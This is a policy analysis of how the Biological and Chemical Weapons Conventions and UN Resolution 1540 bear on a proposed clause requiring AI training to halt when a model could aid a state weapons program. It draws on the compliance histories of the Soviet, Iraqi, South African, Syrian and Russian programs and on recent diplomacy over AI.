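Neither treaty mentions AI, and the BWC's parties have not agreed on a new interpretation of its articles since language models became widely used. They tried to review the treaty article by article in 2022 but could not reach consensus, according to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022). Any answer about AI therefore has to be inferred from texts written for other purposes, though parts of it are well supported.

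Training a general-purpose model almost certainly breaches neither treaty, even if the model could help a weapons program. The BWC bans agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery. A model is not an agent or a toxin, and a general-purpose one is not equipment designed to spread disease. It also doesn't meet the CWC's definition of a chemical weapon, and its developer has an ordinary commercial purpose. If having knowledge useful to a weapons program were enough for a breach, every country with a good university microbiology department would be in breach.

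The answer changes if a government trains a model *in order to* design a weapon. Both treaties forbid developing the weapons by any method, and the training would be a step in development. But neither treaty defines "develop", and Article I of the BWC does not mention research, so an accused government could argue that its model had produced only studies. The treaty does not define where research ends, though that defense would get weaker as the work came closer to a usable weapon.

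A more ambitious argument relies on Article IV. If a government knows that a model built on its territory could help people there make a biological weapon, and it does nothing, it has arguably failed to take the "necessary measures" to prevent such work. This seems a reasonable basis for requiring safeguards, but it is a weak basis for requiring a halt, because the article lets each party choose its measures, and a government could say that filters, secure weights and criminal penalties were enough.

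*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) looks outside the weapons treaties and derives an obligation to regulate AI from the right to life in human rights law. It argues that designers who go ahead despite a grave risk should bear more responsibility, and that being unable to predict what a system will do doesn't excuse them. If this is right, a government might have to restrain a dangerous model that no weapons treaty prohibits. But this general duty to protect people doesn't specify the level of capability at which a government should stop training.

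### Does giving a foreign government access?

Whether a supplier breaches the treaties depends heavily on what it knows. If a government gives another state's weapons laboratory access to a model and knows what the laboratory will use it for, it very probably breaches both treaties. Both prohibit assistance "in any way", so it would be hard to argue that software does not count. A breach of the BWC would be slightly harder to establish if the model helped only with design and the recipient never tried to manufacture anything.

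At the other extreme, selling ordinary model access to a foreign ministry of health is lawful, and Article X encourages that kind of exchange. The difficult cases are in between, where the supplier has suspicions but no proof, or where it sells to a government that runs both hospitals and a secret laboratory.

Neither treaty states how much the supplier must know. Under the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the UN's International Law Commission, a state that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful for the helper. The International Court of Justice treated this rule as customary law in 2007. By analogy, a supplier that could have guessed its help would serve a weapons program, but didn't know, would probably not be liable. The 2011 BWC Review Conference asked parties to be more careful, by authorizing transfers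 relevant to the treaty only when the intended use is permitted.

A company's sale is also not automatically an act of its government. The government is responsible for controlling exports, and national rules can be much stricter than the treaties. According to Lawfare, an American who shares AI prompts containing controlled biological information with a Canadian colleague in Manhattan has exported that information to Canada under American rules. These rules also complicate testing models for dangerous biological knowledge, because sharing controlled information with a British colleague in California counts as an export too.

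Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download is harder to classify. A weapons program could take a copy, but the publisher has not chosen to help any particular state, so calling this assistance under the BWC's Article III would stretch the term. The government might still have failed to take the national measures required by Article IV if it knew how dangerous the model was.

### What about a party's own defensive work?

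Whether parties may use AI for protective work is the most settled of the AI questions. Both treaties expressly allow such work, so a party may use a model to develop vaccines, treatments, detectors or protective equipment. The model does not become illegal just because the same knowledge would help an attacker. But in 2011 the BWC's parties agreed that experiments releasing harmful pathogens into the open air are inconsistent with the treaty if they have no peaceful or protective justification. It is much less clear that a government could use a model to create a new threat in order to study defenses against it, and other states would have to judge its purpose largely from what it chose to tell them.

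A model could give much the same help to a lawful defensive laboratory as to an illegal weapons laboratory. The treaties distinguish the two by purpose, which a test of the model's ability cannot measure. If a halt clause relies on such a test, a government reluctant to halt training could therefore explain a worrying result by saying that the help is for defensive work.

### Whose program does the halt clause mean?

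The example clause refers to "a state biological or chemical weapons program" without specifying which state. The three possibilities have different implications for the promises already in force.

If the halt clause covers a party's own weapons program, a government would trigger it by reporting that its model could help its own weapons scientists. A BWC member that reported this about biological weapons work would be admitting that it is violating the treaty, and so would a CWC member that reported it about chemical weapons work. That government would have no good reason to stop at halting AI training, because it already has a duty to end the program. The clause would be oddly mild, since it would ask a state in breach of a weapons ban only to pause AI training. The clause could not make the program legal, because a few states cannot release one another from promises they made to nearly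 every country. But it could look as though the parties had decided to tolerate the program.

Reporting uplift to another party's weapons program means accusing a fellow member of the agreement. Governments do make such accusations when it suits them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes US allegations that Russia and North Korea violated the BWC, and Russian allegations against the United States. But a halt clause would require an accusation whenever a model reached the threshold. It would also bypass the BWC's own procedures for consultation and for complaints backed by evidence.

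If a government believes that its model could help a neighbor's secret weapons program, its first duty under Article III is to keep the neighbor from getting that help. It must refuse the neighbor access and protect the model's weights, but the halt in the clause does neither. If refused access, the accused neighbor could object that it was being denied its Article X right to peaceful technology.

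**The program of a state outside the agreement.** This reading is the most comfortable for negotiators, because no party has to confess or accuse a partner. It still raises the question of breach, because almost any outsider would have made the same promise about biological weapons as the insiders. A halt agreement might have only two parties or ten, while UNODA counts 189 parties to the BWC and SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* counts 190. Among the few exceptions at the time of the 2022 review conference were Egypt and Syria, which had signed the BWC but not ratified it, and Israel, which had done neither. A biological program in such a state would not violate the BWC, although other rules of international law, such as the ban on using biological weapons in war, could still apply.

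This reading also makes the purpose of the halt harder to explain. The parties would give up training because of what an outsider might do, while the outsider could keep training its own models. Halting makes sense only if the outsider depends on the parties' models, by buying access or stealing weights, or if the parties can stop it from building its own. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have parties help, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent dangerous AI development in states that had not joined. It would also deny non-parties access that members have. Because it targets AI far more capable than people, the outsiders' weapons history is irrelevant. Under a clause about weapons programs, the parties would have to decide which outsiders they suspected and explain why those states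 should lose access to technology that may also have peaceful uses.

### Can a state program serve as a yardstick?

A defender of the clause has a good reply to all three readings, which is that "state program" might describe a level of skill and resources without implying that any such program exists. Engineers can design a bridge for a 60-ton truck without claiming that anyone nearby owns one. Anthropic's 2025 appendix used a state weapons team as such a standard, without alleging anything against a particular government.

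Under this reply, a government could announce that its model had reached the standard without implying a breach, because it would not be admitting to a program or attributing one to anyone else. The standard could be met even if every BWC party were in full compliance. The example clause does not currently make this clear, and drafters would do well to add that the trigger applies whether or not any such program exists.

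The clause would still have to specify how a state program serves as the yardstick. Testers could ask whether a weaker team with the model could perform as well as a state laboratory, or they could ask how much further an imaginary state program would get with the model. These tests can give different answers about the same model. A model that raises a group of recent graduates to the level of a state laboratory but provides nothing new to the laboratory's own scientists would meet the first test and show no uplift on the second. A model that helped only with the last problems facing experienced weapons scientists could have the opposite result.

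The first version is easier to write and test. Programs that have since closed offer some evidence of what a state team could do, and defensive scientists could help judge whether a weaker team had caught up. But this version mainly measures how far a model spreads abilities that some states have had before. It could miss a model whose main effect was to improve a state program, which is the case the example clause is meant to catch.

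The second version keeps that aim, but somebody has to specify what knowledge the imaginary program already has and what it lacks. If the specification is vague, governments can argue about any result, but if it is detailed and realistic, other governments will ask where the details came from. A moderately funded program with a shortage of particular specialists might look uncomfortably like a real country's program, possibly that of the country that wrote the specification.

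Even if the weapons program in the standard is hypothetical, a real party owns the model. When that party reports that its model meets the standard, both it and its rivals learn that it has a tool good enough for a state weapons program. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors who could tell the rivals whether the party was using the model for vaccines or weapons.

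## Have states kept to these treaties?

Most parties to the BWC and the CWC have probably complied with them. But several governments have secretly run banned weapons programs, and other countries usually took ten years or more to confirm them. The largest known violator of the BWC, the Soviet Union, was one of its three depositaries, the governments that hold the official text and record who has joined.

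### The Soviet Union

The BWC became binding on the Soviet Union when it entered into force in March 1975. At the time, the Soviet government was expanding its biological weapons program, largely through Biopreparat, a network of institutes it had created a year or two earlier and presented as a civilian drug and vaccine organization. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, estimated that the whole program employed more than 60,000 people at its peak.

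In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Émigrés brought the news to the West within months, and in 1980 the United States asked for an explanation. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western scientists disagreed for years about whether to believe them, because outsiders could not visit. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson took a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been. They reported in *Science* in 1994 that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

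The accident had made other governments suspicious, but they learned the size of the program from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and fled to Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with his account, and in 1991 Soviet officials let foreign experts visit a few sites while still denying that the offensive program existed. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak, admitted that the military had caused it. Russia told the other BWC parties that its offensive program had lasted until March 1992, so it had violated the treaty for 17 years.

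Russia also agreed in 1992 to let American and British experts inspect its laboratories. The visits stopped within a few years and never included the main military sites, so outsiders have been unable to confirm that the program completely ended.

Alibek later said that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was running a secret program too. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, but the BWC gave Soviet officials no way to check.

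### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, so it was not a state party during its main biological weapons program. A signatory is supposed to avoid defeating a treaty's purpose, but that duty is weaker than those of a full member. Iraq revived an abandoned program in the mid-1980s and, by its own later account, had filled more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents by the 1991 Gulf War.

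After the war the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up these weapons and sent inspectors with far greater powers than any arms treaty provides. The inspectors still took four years to get an admission from Iraq, which at first acknowledged only defensive research. They compared its statements with suppliers' records and found that it had imported far more laboratory material than its civilian explanation could account for. In July 1995 Iraq conceded that it had produced biological agents. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of his weapons programs, defected the next month. Iraq admitted only after his defection that it had loaded the agents into weapons, and it handed over a large store of documents.

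In 2002, American intelligence agencies wrongly judged, with high confidence, that Iraq had biological weapons again. They relied heavily on an Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile laboratories. Inspectors searched the country after the 2003 invasion and found no such weapons.

South Africa had been a BWC party for six years when its apartheid government started Project Coast in 1981. The program was small, with perhaps a few hundred staff, who worked for companies the military secretly controlled. Chandré Gould and Peter Folb describe it in *Project Coast* (2002), a history published by the UN's disarmament research institute. Much of the biological work went into poisons for killing individual opponents of the government.

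The British and American governments privately pressed South Africa about its chemical and biological weapons program in the early 1990s. The public learned most of the details after police arrested Wouter Basson, the army doctor who led the program, on drug charges in 1997 and recovered trunks full of documents. Its scientists testified to the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission the following year, after the government that had ordered the work had lost power.

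### Syria and Russia under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The CWC has a better record, at least for large stockpiles. In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that its members had destroyed all the weapons they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes of chemicals. Some members also opened former programs to inspection. China declared in 1997 that it had once had a small offensive program, and inspectors have since made more than 500 visits to verify that it is gone, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*.

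Syria had not joined the CWC when it built its arsenal, so possessing the weapons did not violate that treaty. It joined in 2013 to avoid American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Bashar al-Assad's government then declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy.

From 2014 onward, OPCW staff found gaps in Syria's declaration that Syrian officials never explained. International investigators also concluded that Syrian forces had kept using chemical weapons, including sarin in Khan Shaykhun in 2017. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but they could not make Assad reveal what he had kept. His government fell in December 2024, and its successor has cooperated. In August 2026 Syria and the OPCW destroyed 42 leftover munitions, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National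 Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, which also welcomes the return of Syria's voting rights.

Russia had declared the world's largest stockpile of chemical weapons, about 40,000 tonnes, and the OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that it had destroyed all of it. Less than six months later, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. The Skripals survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died in July 2018. In 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived another Novichok poisoning. OPCW laboratories confirmed the identity of the poison used in Salisbury, but it was not their job to say who had used it.

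Britain blames the Russian state for both attacks. It also considers it highly likely that Russia poisoned Navalny with epibatidine, a rare toxin, in 2024, the year he died in prison. In the same statement, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office accuses Russia of systematically using riot control agents in Ukraine, which the CWC forbids in warfare. Russia denies the accusations. If Britain is right, Russia kept or later made pocket-sized amounts of chemical weapons while complying with the part of the treaty that inspectors could measure in tonnes.

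### What does the United States accuse other states of now?

The US State Department's treaty compliance report, due by April 15 each year, is the broadest public list of suspected violations. *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), the latest edition that appears to be public, has BWC entries on China, North Korea, Iran and Russia.

The State Department is more certain about some of the four states than others, and its firmest charge is against Russia. In its 2021 report, quoted in a measure in the U.S. Congress, it assessed that Russia "maintains an offensive BW [biological weapons] program" in violation of Articles I and II. It has also said for several years that North Korea has an offensive program. It is more cautious about Iran and China. In the 2024 edition, it said that Chinese research had "potential BW applications",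 including possible military work on toxins. Such research is compatible with either a weapons program or a defensive one.

A year later the department added that China's military was using artificial intelligence in research of this kind, according to The Washington Times (2025). Of these accusations, this one is the closest to the situation in the halt clause. Even if true, it does not establish that China has a weapons program or that AI helped the researchers much.

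The State Department also believes that China did offensive work until 1987, three years after it joined the BWC, and never fully disclosed it. The Washington Times (2022) reports that Chinese officials had refused two years in a row to meet their American counterparts about these concerns. All four governments deny having biological weapons programs, and China says it has never had one.

The United States has made similar charges about chemical weapons, finding in 2022 that Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria had failed to keep their CWC commitments (Hernández and Quinn, 2022, *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*).

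Readers can check little of this. The U.S. Department of State (2024) says that the evidence comes from the intelligence agencies, which keep most of it secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized the 2020 edition for offering little evidence. The United States is also a rival of the countries it accuses, and its list of them has changed. According to the Arms Control Association, a report covering 2002 and 2003 named six countries under the BWC, including Cuba and Syria. A country could drop off the list because it ended its program, because it never had one, or because American analysts lost confidence in their sources.

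This doesn't make the charges false. American officials were right about Sverdlovsk when many scientists doubted them, but they were wrong about Iraq in 2002. An outsider reading the two accusations at the time could not easily have told which was true.

Nuclear testing is easier to check, though still not easy. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020. The head of the international monitoring organization replied the same day that its sensors had detected nothing consistent with a test, but they can reliably detect only explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more (Hansler and Atwood, 2026, *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*). A smaller test remained possible, but it was clear which part of the claim was still in dispute. The BWC has no monitoring network that could narrow a dispute this way. The UN Secretary-General can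 send experts to investigate an alleged *use* of biological weapons, but not to investigate a secret laboratory whose weapons have never been used.

### Why does the BWC still have no inspectors?

Governments came closest to adding inspections between 1995 and 2001, when they negotiated a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty. The draft, nearly complete by early 2001, would have required states to make declarations about relevant laboratories and allow visits and investigations. The United States rejected it in July 2001. The Bush administration argued that inspectors would probably miss a determined cheat, because a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory, and that their visits could expose American defensive work and companies' trade secrets.

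Iraq provides evidence for both sides of that argument. Inspectors with far more power than the protocol would have granted took four years to get a confession, so occasional visits might well have missed a careful violator. But they caught Iraq in a lie by comparing its declarations with other records, before any defector helped them. The protocol might have made cheating harder and more expensive without reliably detecting it.

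The treaty's complaint procedures have not made up for the lack of inspectors. In 1997 Cuba alleged that an American aircraft had spread a crop pest, and the consultations ended without an agreed conclusion. In 2022 Russia complained that the United States was supporting military biological work at laboratories in Ukraine. The United States and Ukraine denied this and said the laboratories protected public health. The Security Council did not approve Russia's proposed investigation; only Russia and China voted for it, with three members against and ten abstaining.

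The proposal fell short of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even if no country had a veto. A UN official told the Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons program in Ukraine, but also that it had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. The vote followed political alliances and no one inspected the laboratories, and much the same might have happened if the accusation had been true.

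Later in 2022 the BWC's parties set up a Working Group to strengthen the treaty. Its agenda includes compliance and verification. Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the conference that created the group, says including them ended a 21-year deadlock. But the group decides by consensus, so any delegation can block a result. It did not finish its report in December 2025 as planned. Russia then blocked the agenda of the annual meeting that was supposed to act on the report, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, an account in The Trench by an arms control specialist who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years.

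The Working Group's latest completed session was its ninth, in August 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft text. However, none of the text takes effect unless they agree on all of it. Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions, and the United States also held up some passages. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies export controls as one of the hardest disputes, because the treaty's support for peaceful exchange is in tension with its limits on transfers.

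The draft report proposes another group, open to all parties, to develop possible verification measures. Even if the talks succeeded completely, they would not create an inspectorate. According to a machine transcript from the United Nations, delegates agreed that the new group would discuss forbidden activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment for delivering them. They had not settled whether any resulting measures could be legally binding, which the United States had questioned earlier in the week.

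The tenth session, scheduled for December 7 to 11, 2026, is the last before the Working Group's mandate expires. Bencini was optimistic about it but warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". According to CBW Events, some delegates have privately begun to ask whether another forum, such as the 1925 Geneva Protocol, would be a better place to strengthen controls.

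Outside the negotiations, scientists have suggested less ambitious ways to judge compliance. The International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) proposes combining remote surveillance with limited visits and rating countries on a graded scale, with a right of appeal. A graded scale would suit evidence that is usually ambiguous, but it would fit badly with a halt trigger, which eventually requires a yes-or-no decision.

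### President Trump's proposal for AI verification

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the US government had rejected the protocol. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) advised the treaty's parties to spend less time analyzing the details and more time using the political opening.

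The White House published no plan for the idea, and the United States submitted no paper on it to the Working Group that December. Instead, it held a lunchtime event in Geneva, where Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said AI might help collect information for the forms that parties exchange, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and improve the screening of DNA orders. As The Trench notes, DiNanno turned to verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. No working system appears to have followed by the end of the August 2026 session.

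AI could help with some of this work. The UN inspectors in Iraq made their breakthrough by comparing one set of records with another, and software can now do that across far more documents than a small team could read. But the software needs records to compare, and a government with a secret weapons program would leave the program out of its declarations. No BWC rule requires governments to share their purchasing records either. Governments would also have to trust whoever built and ran the system, which would be difficult if the leading AI companies belonged to countries that were accusing one another.

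### What do these cases suggest about a halt trigger?

The table shows how long it took from the start of each violation until outsiders had firm evidence. If the state was not yet bound by the treaty when its program began, the time runs from the start of the program.

| Case | Legal status | Time until firm public evidence | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Soviet biological program** | BWC party from 1975 | 17 years, to 1992 | An accident, a defector, then an official admission |
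| **Iraqi biological program** | Signed the BWC but did not ratify until 1991 | About 10 years, from 1985 to 1995 | UN inspectors, then a defector |
| **South Africa's Project Coast** | BWC party from 1975 | About 16 years, from 1981 to 1997 | An arrest, seized documents and staff testimony |
| **Syria's undeclared weapons** | CWC party from 2013 | Inspectors had doubts within a year; access took 11 years | Inspectors, victims of attacks, then a change of government |
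| **Novichok poisonings** | Russia a CWC party from 1997 | Unknown; at most about 20 years before Salisbury | Victims and laboratory tests; Russia denies responsibility |

Insiders helped expose three of the five cases, but an insider was the first to supply the decisive evidence only in the Soviet case. The count rises to four if it includes Vil Mirzayanov, a Soviet chemist who publicly revealed the Novichok work in the early 1990s, long before the poisonings. Five cases are too few for either share to mean much as a statistic. Changes of government seem to have mattered at least as much as insiders. Russia, South Africa and Syria all became more open after the old leadership lost power, and Libya's new rulers disclosed chemical shells that Muammar Gaddafi had hidden from the OPCW until his fall in 2011.

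These delays are a serious problem for a halt agreement. A frontier training run takes months, so a government that hid one for even two years could finish the model, use it and train its successor before anyone proved a violation. A training run might be easier to detect than a weapons laboratory, because it needs a lot of computing equipment and electricity. The capability test is harder to observe, since a few people could run it in an ordinary office and keep the result to themselves.

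The Soviet program strongly supports the case for a trigger that covers states. It was the largest biological weapons program ever discovered, and no known terrorist group has come close to matching its scientists, money and facilities. A trigger that considered only terrorists would ignore the kind of actor that ran it. The Soviet government had promised in the BWC not to have such a program, so signing the treaty is not enough reason to exempt a state.

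Skeptics can cite the same cases to argue that the trigger would fail, because a government that lied about thousands of weapons scientists would also lie about a test result. This is a good argument against relying on self-reporting, but a weaker one against covering states at all, because leaving them out would not make their programs less dangerous or their promises more reliable. Supporters and skeptics could both be right, since states may be the most capable potential users of a dangerous model, and a clause that depends on their honesty may give little protection against them.

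The sample is also biased because the table leaves out government weapons programs that were never discovered. The discovered programs may have been shorter or more careless than the undiscovered ones, so the true average could be longer than the 10 to 17 years seen here.

The record of known cases also leaves out compliance, which produces no defectors, seized documents or poisoned victims. Nearly 190 states belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, and only the Soviet Union and South Africa have clearly been shown to have run offensive programs while members. That is about 1 percent of the membership, although the real number of violators could be higher. Most of the other members probably never wanted these weapons, so their compliance is little evidence of how a major power that does want them would behave.

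A halt agreement would have far fewer and less typical members, mainly governments with advanced AI industries and large militaries, so the five permanent members of the Security Council are a closer comparison. Russia inherited a proven violation and faces new accusations. The United States accuses China of a violation too, and Russia has accused the United States. Five countries are too few to produce a useful probability, but the 1 percent figure for the whole treaty is almost certainly too low for the states whose participation would matter most.

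## Why do Resolution 1540 and recent AI statements name non-state actors?

The UN Security Council wrote Resolution 1540 to keep weapons from terrorists and traffickers, and it does not cover governments' own weapons programs. Diplomats working on AI have mostly focused on non-state actors too. This lets them avoid accusing one another, but it leaves out state programs like those the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa ran.

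### Terrorists and a black market

Two worries led to the resolution, the first of which was terrorism. In a public debate before the vote, Britain's delegate told the Security Council that Osama bin Laden had called it a duty to obtain weapons of mass destruction, according to the United Nations' *Concerns over Draft's Implications Balanced by Widespread Agreement with Intent*. He also mentioned the chemical attacks in Japan, where the sect Aum Shinrikyo had killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

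The second worry was A. Q. Khan, often called the father of Pakistan's nuclear weapons program, who had built an international network to sell nuclear technology. Western governments exposed the network after stopping a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Khan's customers were governments. RFE/RL reported in 2004 that the network had sold nuclear parts to North Korea and Libya. So one of the main events behind a resolution about non-state actors involved private traders supplying state programs.

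President George W. Bush asked the Council for a resolution in September 2003. *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005) describes how the five permanent members negotiated the early drafts among themselves. One draft called on states to "interdict" suspicious shipments, and China agreed to the resolution only after the negotiators removed that word. They also deleted the phrase "illicit acquisition", which suggested that some governments might acquire these weapons legally. A halt clause about state programs could give a similar impression.

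South Africa objected during the public debate that the draft resolution dealt only with non-state actors and ignored the danger from states. Spain, a co-sponsor, called the subject "clear and limited", and Britain warned that bringing in other issues would risk deadlock. The American ambassador, James Cunningham, spoke of "outlaw regimes" alongside terrorists, according to USINFO's *U.S. Urges Adoption of Resolution on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), but the resolution contains no such phrase.

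### What the resolution requires

The Council adopted Resolution 1540 (2004) unanimously on April 28, 2004. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose binding duties in response to a threat to peace. Chapter VII can also be a basis for sanctions or military force, which worried several delegations. Britain assured them that the text authorized no enforcement action, which would need a new Council decision.

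The resolution imposes three main duties on states.

| Duty | What each state must do | Effect on a government's own program |
|---|---|---|
| **No support** (paragraph 1) | Give no support of any kind to non-state actors that try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | None, because a government laboratory is not a non-state actor |
| **National laws** (paragraph 2) | Pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, transfer or use the weapons, or to assist or finance such attempts | None, because the laws need not cover scientists who follow government orders |
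| **Controls** (paragraph 3) | Account for sensitive materials and secure them, police the borders and control exports | Little, because a secret program can keep good records and strong locks |

Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activities the resolution covers. The definition therefore includes a government scientist who makes a weapon without state authorization, but not a private company that makes weapons on a ministry's orders.

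The negotiating record makes it hard to read Resolution 1540 as covering a state's own weapons scientists. Spain and other supporters stressed how narrow the text was, and South Africa complained that it ignored states. The word "lawful" in the definition of a non-state actor could support the opposite reading, because no BWC party can lawfully authorize biological weapons work and its weapons scientists might therefore count as non-state actors. Even under that reading, the government running the program would have to prosecute its own staff.

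The Council left state programs to the treaties. It decided in paragraph 5 that nothing in the resolution would conflict with or alter the rights and obligations of parties to the BWC, the CWC or the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, or change the work of the OPCW.

The Council also set up a committee of all its members, the 1540 Committee, and called on states to report within six months on the steps they had taken. The committee was meant to last at most two years, but the Council has kept extending it, most recently until November 2032, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2663*. By March 2026, 185 of the 193 UN members had submitted a first report, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026).

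These reports describe a government's laws and controls. They don't cover whether the government has weapons of its own, and the committee has no inspectors who could find out. On the day Pakistan voted for the resolution, its ambassador said the country would never accept inspections of its nuclear facilities, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Decides All States Shall Act to Prevent Proliferation* (2004). This didn't contradict his vote, because the resolution required governments to regulate non-state actors without placing the governments themselves under suspicion.

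### From Seoul to the US-China talks

Twenty years later, governments took the same approach to AI. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 states and a representative of the European Union agreed on the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*. They recognized that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. In the same paragraph, they affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the BWC, the CWC and Resolution 1540.

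This is the closest a large group of governments has come to jointly defining dangerous weapons uplift, although neither China nor Russia signed it. The ministers named help to non-state actors as one way a model could be dangerous, without saying that help to states would be harmless. Their reference to the treaties covers governments in general terms, but a threshold based on their wording would not count uplift to a state program.

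The Seoul wording also points toward safeguards and does not mention halting training. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe "without appropriate mitigations", and to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. By the time that summit met in February 2025, its organizers had shifted the emphasis toward economic opportunity, inclusion and sustainability. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement.

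Speakers at the UN have been less consistent about whom they name. In remarks published by its UN mission, the United Arab Emirates echoed Resolution 1540 by warning the Security Council that non-state actors could misuse AI to acquire weapons of mass destruction. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council in September 2025 that AI "must never lower barriers to acquiring or using prohibited weapons", according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. He named no actor, so his statement applies to governments as well as terrorists. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who spoke after him, described chemical and biological weapons as a risk from "malicious actors", but also warned about misuse of powerful AI by any single country or company.

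UN members discuss what states might do with AI mainly in a separate debate about its use by armed forces. SIPRI reports that the General Assembly and the Security Council have paid increasing attention to that subject since 2023. Because one debate focuses on terrorists and the other on military uses such as choosing targets, it is easy to overlook a government biologist who uses AI in a state weapons program.

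The United States and China have kept closest to the Seoul wording, at least in American accounts of their talks. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said during the Beijing summit in May 2026 that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. The main worry then was hacking, because Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed serious weaknesses in banks' software. In September, Bessent said the next step would be shared protocols on uncontrollable AI agents and on the spread of cyber and biological weapons by non-state actors, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. He apparently did not mention chemical weapons.

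The alert system that the two governments proposed at the same meeting is broader. It would let each side flag AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. That description does not depend on who caused the incident, so in principle it could include one inside a government laboratory. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government could probably choose not to report an incident at its own laboratory without breaking any published rule.

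### Why diplomats prefer to name non-state actors

Rival governments can agree that terrorists are a common enemy. UN officials told the Security Council in February 2026 that Islamic State was making more use of advanced AI (United Nations, 2026). This is far short of using AI to build a biological weapon, which China, Russia and the United States would all like to prevent. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts see room for the two rivals to cooperate on shared vulnerabilities despite mistrust and accusations of AI theft.

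A government can also support a rule about terrorists without admitting anything or accusing a partner. This probably helped the Security Council move quickly in 2004, when it adopted Resolution 1540 seven months after Bush asked for it. Negotiators had earlier spent six years on inspections for the BWC without reaching an agreement. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because 15 Council members can decide faster than a conference of all the parties, but the five permanent members would have been much slower to approve a resolution that put their own laboratories under suspicion.

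Uplift to non-state actors is also easier to test, at least for those with little skill, because researchers can recruit novices but not a government's secret weapons scientists. This advantage shrinks as the hypothetical terrorists become better funded and trained. For the well-resourced team in Anthropic's current top threshold, uplift is nearly as hard to test when the team works for a terrorist group as when it works for a ministry.

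Safeguards such as filters and secure model weights also work better against terrorists than against states, since they may not keep out a developer's own government. Diplomats who name non-state actors are choosing a problem that companies know how to reduce.

Finally, governments can argue that they don't need to name states, because the BWC and the CWC already bind them. Algeria made this argument in 2004, when it said that the draft resolution should only fill the gap left by the treaties. This is a good legal argument, since a second promise not to have a biological weapons program would add little to the first. It is much weaker as an argument about risk, because the Soviet Union violated the BWC for 17 years while bound by it.

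### What the choice leaves out

The main objection to naming non-state actors is that, judged by past capability, states are the greater danger. Governments have run all the largest known weapons programs, while Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to make biological weapons failed even though it had money, laboratories and university-trained scientists.

Supporters of the narrow wording can use the same example, because a group that failed for lack of skill might gain more from a model than a state with experienced scientists would. States have historically been the more capable actors, but that doesn't establish which actor AI would help more.

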